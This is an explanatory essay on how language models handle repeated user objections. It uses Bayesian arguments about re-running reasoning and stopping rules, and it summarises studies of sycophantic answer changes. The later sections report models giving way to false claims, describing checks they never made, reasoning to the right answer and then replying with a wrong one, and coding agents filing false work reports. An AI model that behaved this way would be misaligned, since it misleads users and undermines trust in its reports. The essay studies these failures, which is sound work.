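A model that re-solves a problem several times also has to decide when to stop. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 70 per cent of runs, and its errors are independent. It has answered yes, and a user objects. If it runs again and gets yes, the likelihood ratio in favour of yes is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3.

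Now suppose the model re-runs its reasoning up to five times and stops as soon as one run gives yes. It will get a yes 99.8 per cent of the time if yes is right, and 83.2 per cent of the time if no is right, because it needs only one wrong run in five. The statement "I worked it out again and got yes" now has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. With no limit on the number of runs, the ratio would be 1, as in Titelbaum's no-lose investigations.

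The damage comes from ignoring the unwelcome runs. A reasoner who got no, no and then yes, and who counts all three, has a likelihood ratio of

(0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.43

which correctly favours no. If the runs are independent, Bayes' rule gives the right answer whatever made the reasoner stop, provided that every run goes into the calculation. Successive attempts in one conversation are not independent, however, since each is visible to the next.

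Users can impose a biased stopping rule without meaning to, by objecting until the model agrees and then leaving. If each objection has a 10 per cent chance of making the model give way, even when it contains no evidence, the model has a 41 per cent chance of giving way within five objections and a 93 per cent chance within 25.

A model can also stop too late. In one of Pagadala and colleagues' search tests, the researchers put a passage that settled the question into Nemotron's context at the start. In 19 of 51 attempts, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then gave no answer.

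The simplest safeguard is to fix the number of runs before seeing any results. Another, from *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on measuring model performance, is to stop once the estimate is precise enough. This rule doesn't favour either side, because it depends on the width of the uncertainty range rather than on which answer is ahead. But a precise estimate can still be wrong if the runs share an error. In the worked example, a sensible plan would be one fresh run followed by a different method.

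### Models under repeated objection

In 2023, the FlipFlop experiment showed that just asking models "Are you sure?" often made them change their answers, and that the changes frequently lowered accuracy. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) describe this result in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. In their own experiment, they tested nine reasoning models. After a model answered a factual question correctly, they challenged it with eight objections in random order.

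GPT-5.1 changed to a wrong answer at some point on 33 of the 578 questions it had got right. Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664. Claude often returned to the right answer later, and on 94 questions it went back and forth at least three times. In every model, suggesting a particular wrong answer was the most or second most effective objection. A claim to be an expert was usually the least effective, although according to the table of users it should be the most effective if the claim were credible.

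More recent models still give in if the user persists long enough. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who wrote a new objection to each reply, for up to 25 turns. On 100 questions that contained a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted the falsehood 25 per cent of the time within five turns and 65 per cent within 25. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 51 and 97 per cent, with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in between. These figures include the 2 to 8 per cent of questions on which the model did not state the correct position at the start. Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave in, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have recovered, as Claude 4.5 often did in the earlier experiment.

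Neither experiment shows how much weight a model should give to an objection. Li and colleagues objected only to right answers, and the user in Tang and colleagues' experiment was always wrong. A model that followed the worked example in handling objections would do badly in both, because an objection was never a sign of error.

### Working it out again or merely reconsidering

Re-deriving an answer should be more useful than just deciding whether to keep it. A clean test would hide the first answer and the objection from one group of runs and show them to another. No study covered here does this, but two come close.

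Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Some could write at most 96 tokens before giving a final answer, while others could write up to 1,024, usually enough to work through the question.

| Model and test | Maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
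|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

When the two Qwen models had room to reason in their replies to the objection, they corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. But they had given their first answers without reasoning, so the longer reply was their first chance to work through the question. That reasoning might have helped just as much without the objection, and Lee had no comparison that could test this.

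Lee also gives a rule for when objections improve accuracy. They help if

share of answers that are right < corrected ÷ (corrected + abandoned)

where the last two terms are the rates in the table. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the limit is 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6), or 76 per cent. Only 66 per cent of its first answers were right, so the objections helped. Lee's user challenged every answer. Real users who object mostly to wrong answers would make reconsidering more worthwhile, because the relevant share is then the accuracy of the answers they challenge, which is 61 per cent in the worked example instead of 90.

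Very small models can fail this test. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters abandoned more than 40 per cent of their right answers and corrected only 12.5 and 14 per cent of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, objections would help such models only if fewer than about a quarter of their initial answers were right.

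The other study, by Huang and Zhang, included arithmetic problems about the value of a counter after many rounds of a simple program. They recorded whether each reply showed new calculations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 15 per cent of replies when there was no objection, but in 70 to 91 per cent after most of the politely worded objections. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies with new calculations ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave way without calculating. When a user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, it changed its own in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no work, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. The study did not control when the models recalculated, so the difference in outcomes may partly reflect which problems they recalculated and how capable the two models are.

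Huang and Zhang also replaced Sonnet 4.6's earlier reply with a complete derivation that was either correct or wrong at one step. After one kind of bare challenge, the model abandoned the correct derivation 6 per cent of the time and the faulty one 57 per cent of the time. After another kind, the figures were 4 and 38 per cent. Keeping its answer therefore gave a likelihood ratio in favour of that answer being right of 94 ÷ 43, or 2.2, after the first challenge and 96 ÷ 62, or 1.5, after the second. These are close to the ratio of about 2 for a matching run in the worked example. The model was also less likely to correct a wrong answer that came with a faulty derivation than one that came without any working. The experiment covered only 21 settings of one kind of problem, and some of its results did not clearly replicate on new problems.

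### Hold firm, give way or suspend judgement?

If a run uninfluenced by the objection gives the same answer, the model in the worked example has good reason to keep it. Suppose the user proposes a rival answer that is right in 80 per cent of the cases where the model is wrong. After the objection, the rival has about a 31 per cent chance of being right. After the matching run, its chance falls to about 19 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the original. If the model switched to please the user, its new answer would probably be wrong.

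The argument for holding firm must rest on how often a re-derived answer that matches the original is right. Under Christensen's Independence principle, the model can't dismiss the objection merely because it contradicts the answer. The model also usually isn't as well placed as the diner in Careful Checking. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that the confidence a model states in words reflects its readiness to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. Feeling sure, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, is therefore a poor substitute for the diner's personal information.

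Sometimes the model should defer to the user even when a fresh run matches its original answer. If the user is the careful expert, the answer still has only a 17 per cent chance of being right after a match, and the expert's correction is probably better. The model should also defer to a user who has a better source, such as the printed bill or the output of a calculator.

Between these cases, it may be best to suspend judgement. Suppose that a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and that giving no answer does no harm or good. The model should then answer only if it is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. A match from the different method (86 per cent) passes this threshold, but a matching fresh run (76 per cent) does not. For a question about a medicine dose, the threshold would be much higher, and none of the checks in the example would reach it.

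A model that suspends judgement can still say which answer it thinks more likely and what would settle the matter. It doesn't have to adopt the user's answer or apologise for an error that nobody has found. If it re-derived its answer after seeing the objection, and has no idea how much the objection influenced the re-derivation, it should put the probability that its answer is right between 61 and 76 per cent.

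### What the model can truthfully say about its check

Models sometimes describe checks they did not make. In one of Huang and Zhang's replays, Haiku 4.5 had correctly followed a program through 54 rounds. After a user disagreed, it wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. Models can also concede an error without changing their answer. OLMo-2 began about 80 per cent of its replies to Lee's objection with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but usually kept its answer if it had been right.

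A model can also re-derive the right answer and then give a different one in its reply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, compared the reasoning of Qwen3-32B with the answers it gave after a series of objections. In about half of the cases where it first changed from a right answer to a wrong one, its reasoning had still reached the right answer. In one case, the question was where in the throat a kind of tissue is found, and the user objected only by asking "Are you sure?" The model went through the options in its reasoning and confirmed its original choice, C, but replied D. With reasoning switched off, the model gave in more often overall (on 30 per cent of the questions in one set, compared with 12 per cent with reasoning on).

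At the points where models gave in and their reasoning was available, Tang and colleagues found the correct position in that reasoning 50 to 89 per cent of the time. In one conversation about whether traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correcting note, but the reply left the note out. In such cases, the model re-derived the correct answer but misreported it to the user.

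Li and colleagues tried to fix mismatches between the reply and the reasoning by regenerating answers to match the reasoning's conclusion, but this did more harm than good on both sets of multiple-choice questions. They attribute the harm to the reasoning, which also contained the wrong answer that the user had suggested.

False reports are common in other work too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that AI programming agents wrote about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users disputed them, most overstated what the agent had achieved.

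The model should describe its check in enough detail for the user to judge how strong the evidence is. For example, it can say "I multiplied 47 by 68 again, with my first answer and your objection in view, and got 3,196" if that is what happened. It shouldn't say "I have independently verified the answer", because the second result may have depended on the first. If it tried three times and got two different answers, it should report all three attempts. It should say it used a program only if it ran one, and give a percentage only if it can say where the figure comes from.

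The model can tell the user which mistakes its check could have caught. Repeating the multiplication might expose a forgotten carry, for instance, but only the user can check whether the invoice says 41 instead of 47. The model can't say whether it would have noticed an error if there had been one, because one re-run that gives the same answer doesn't show that.
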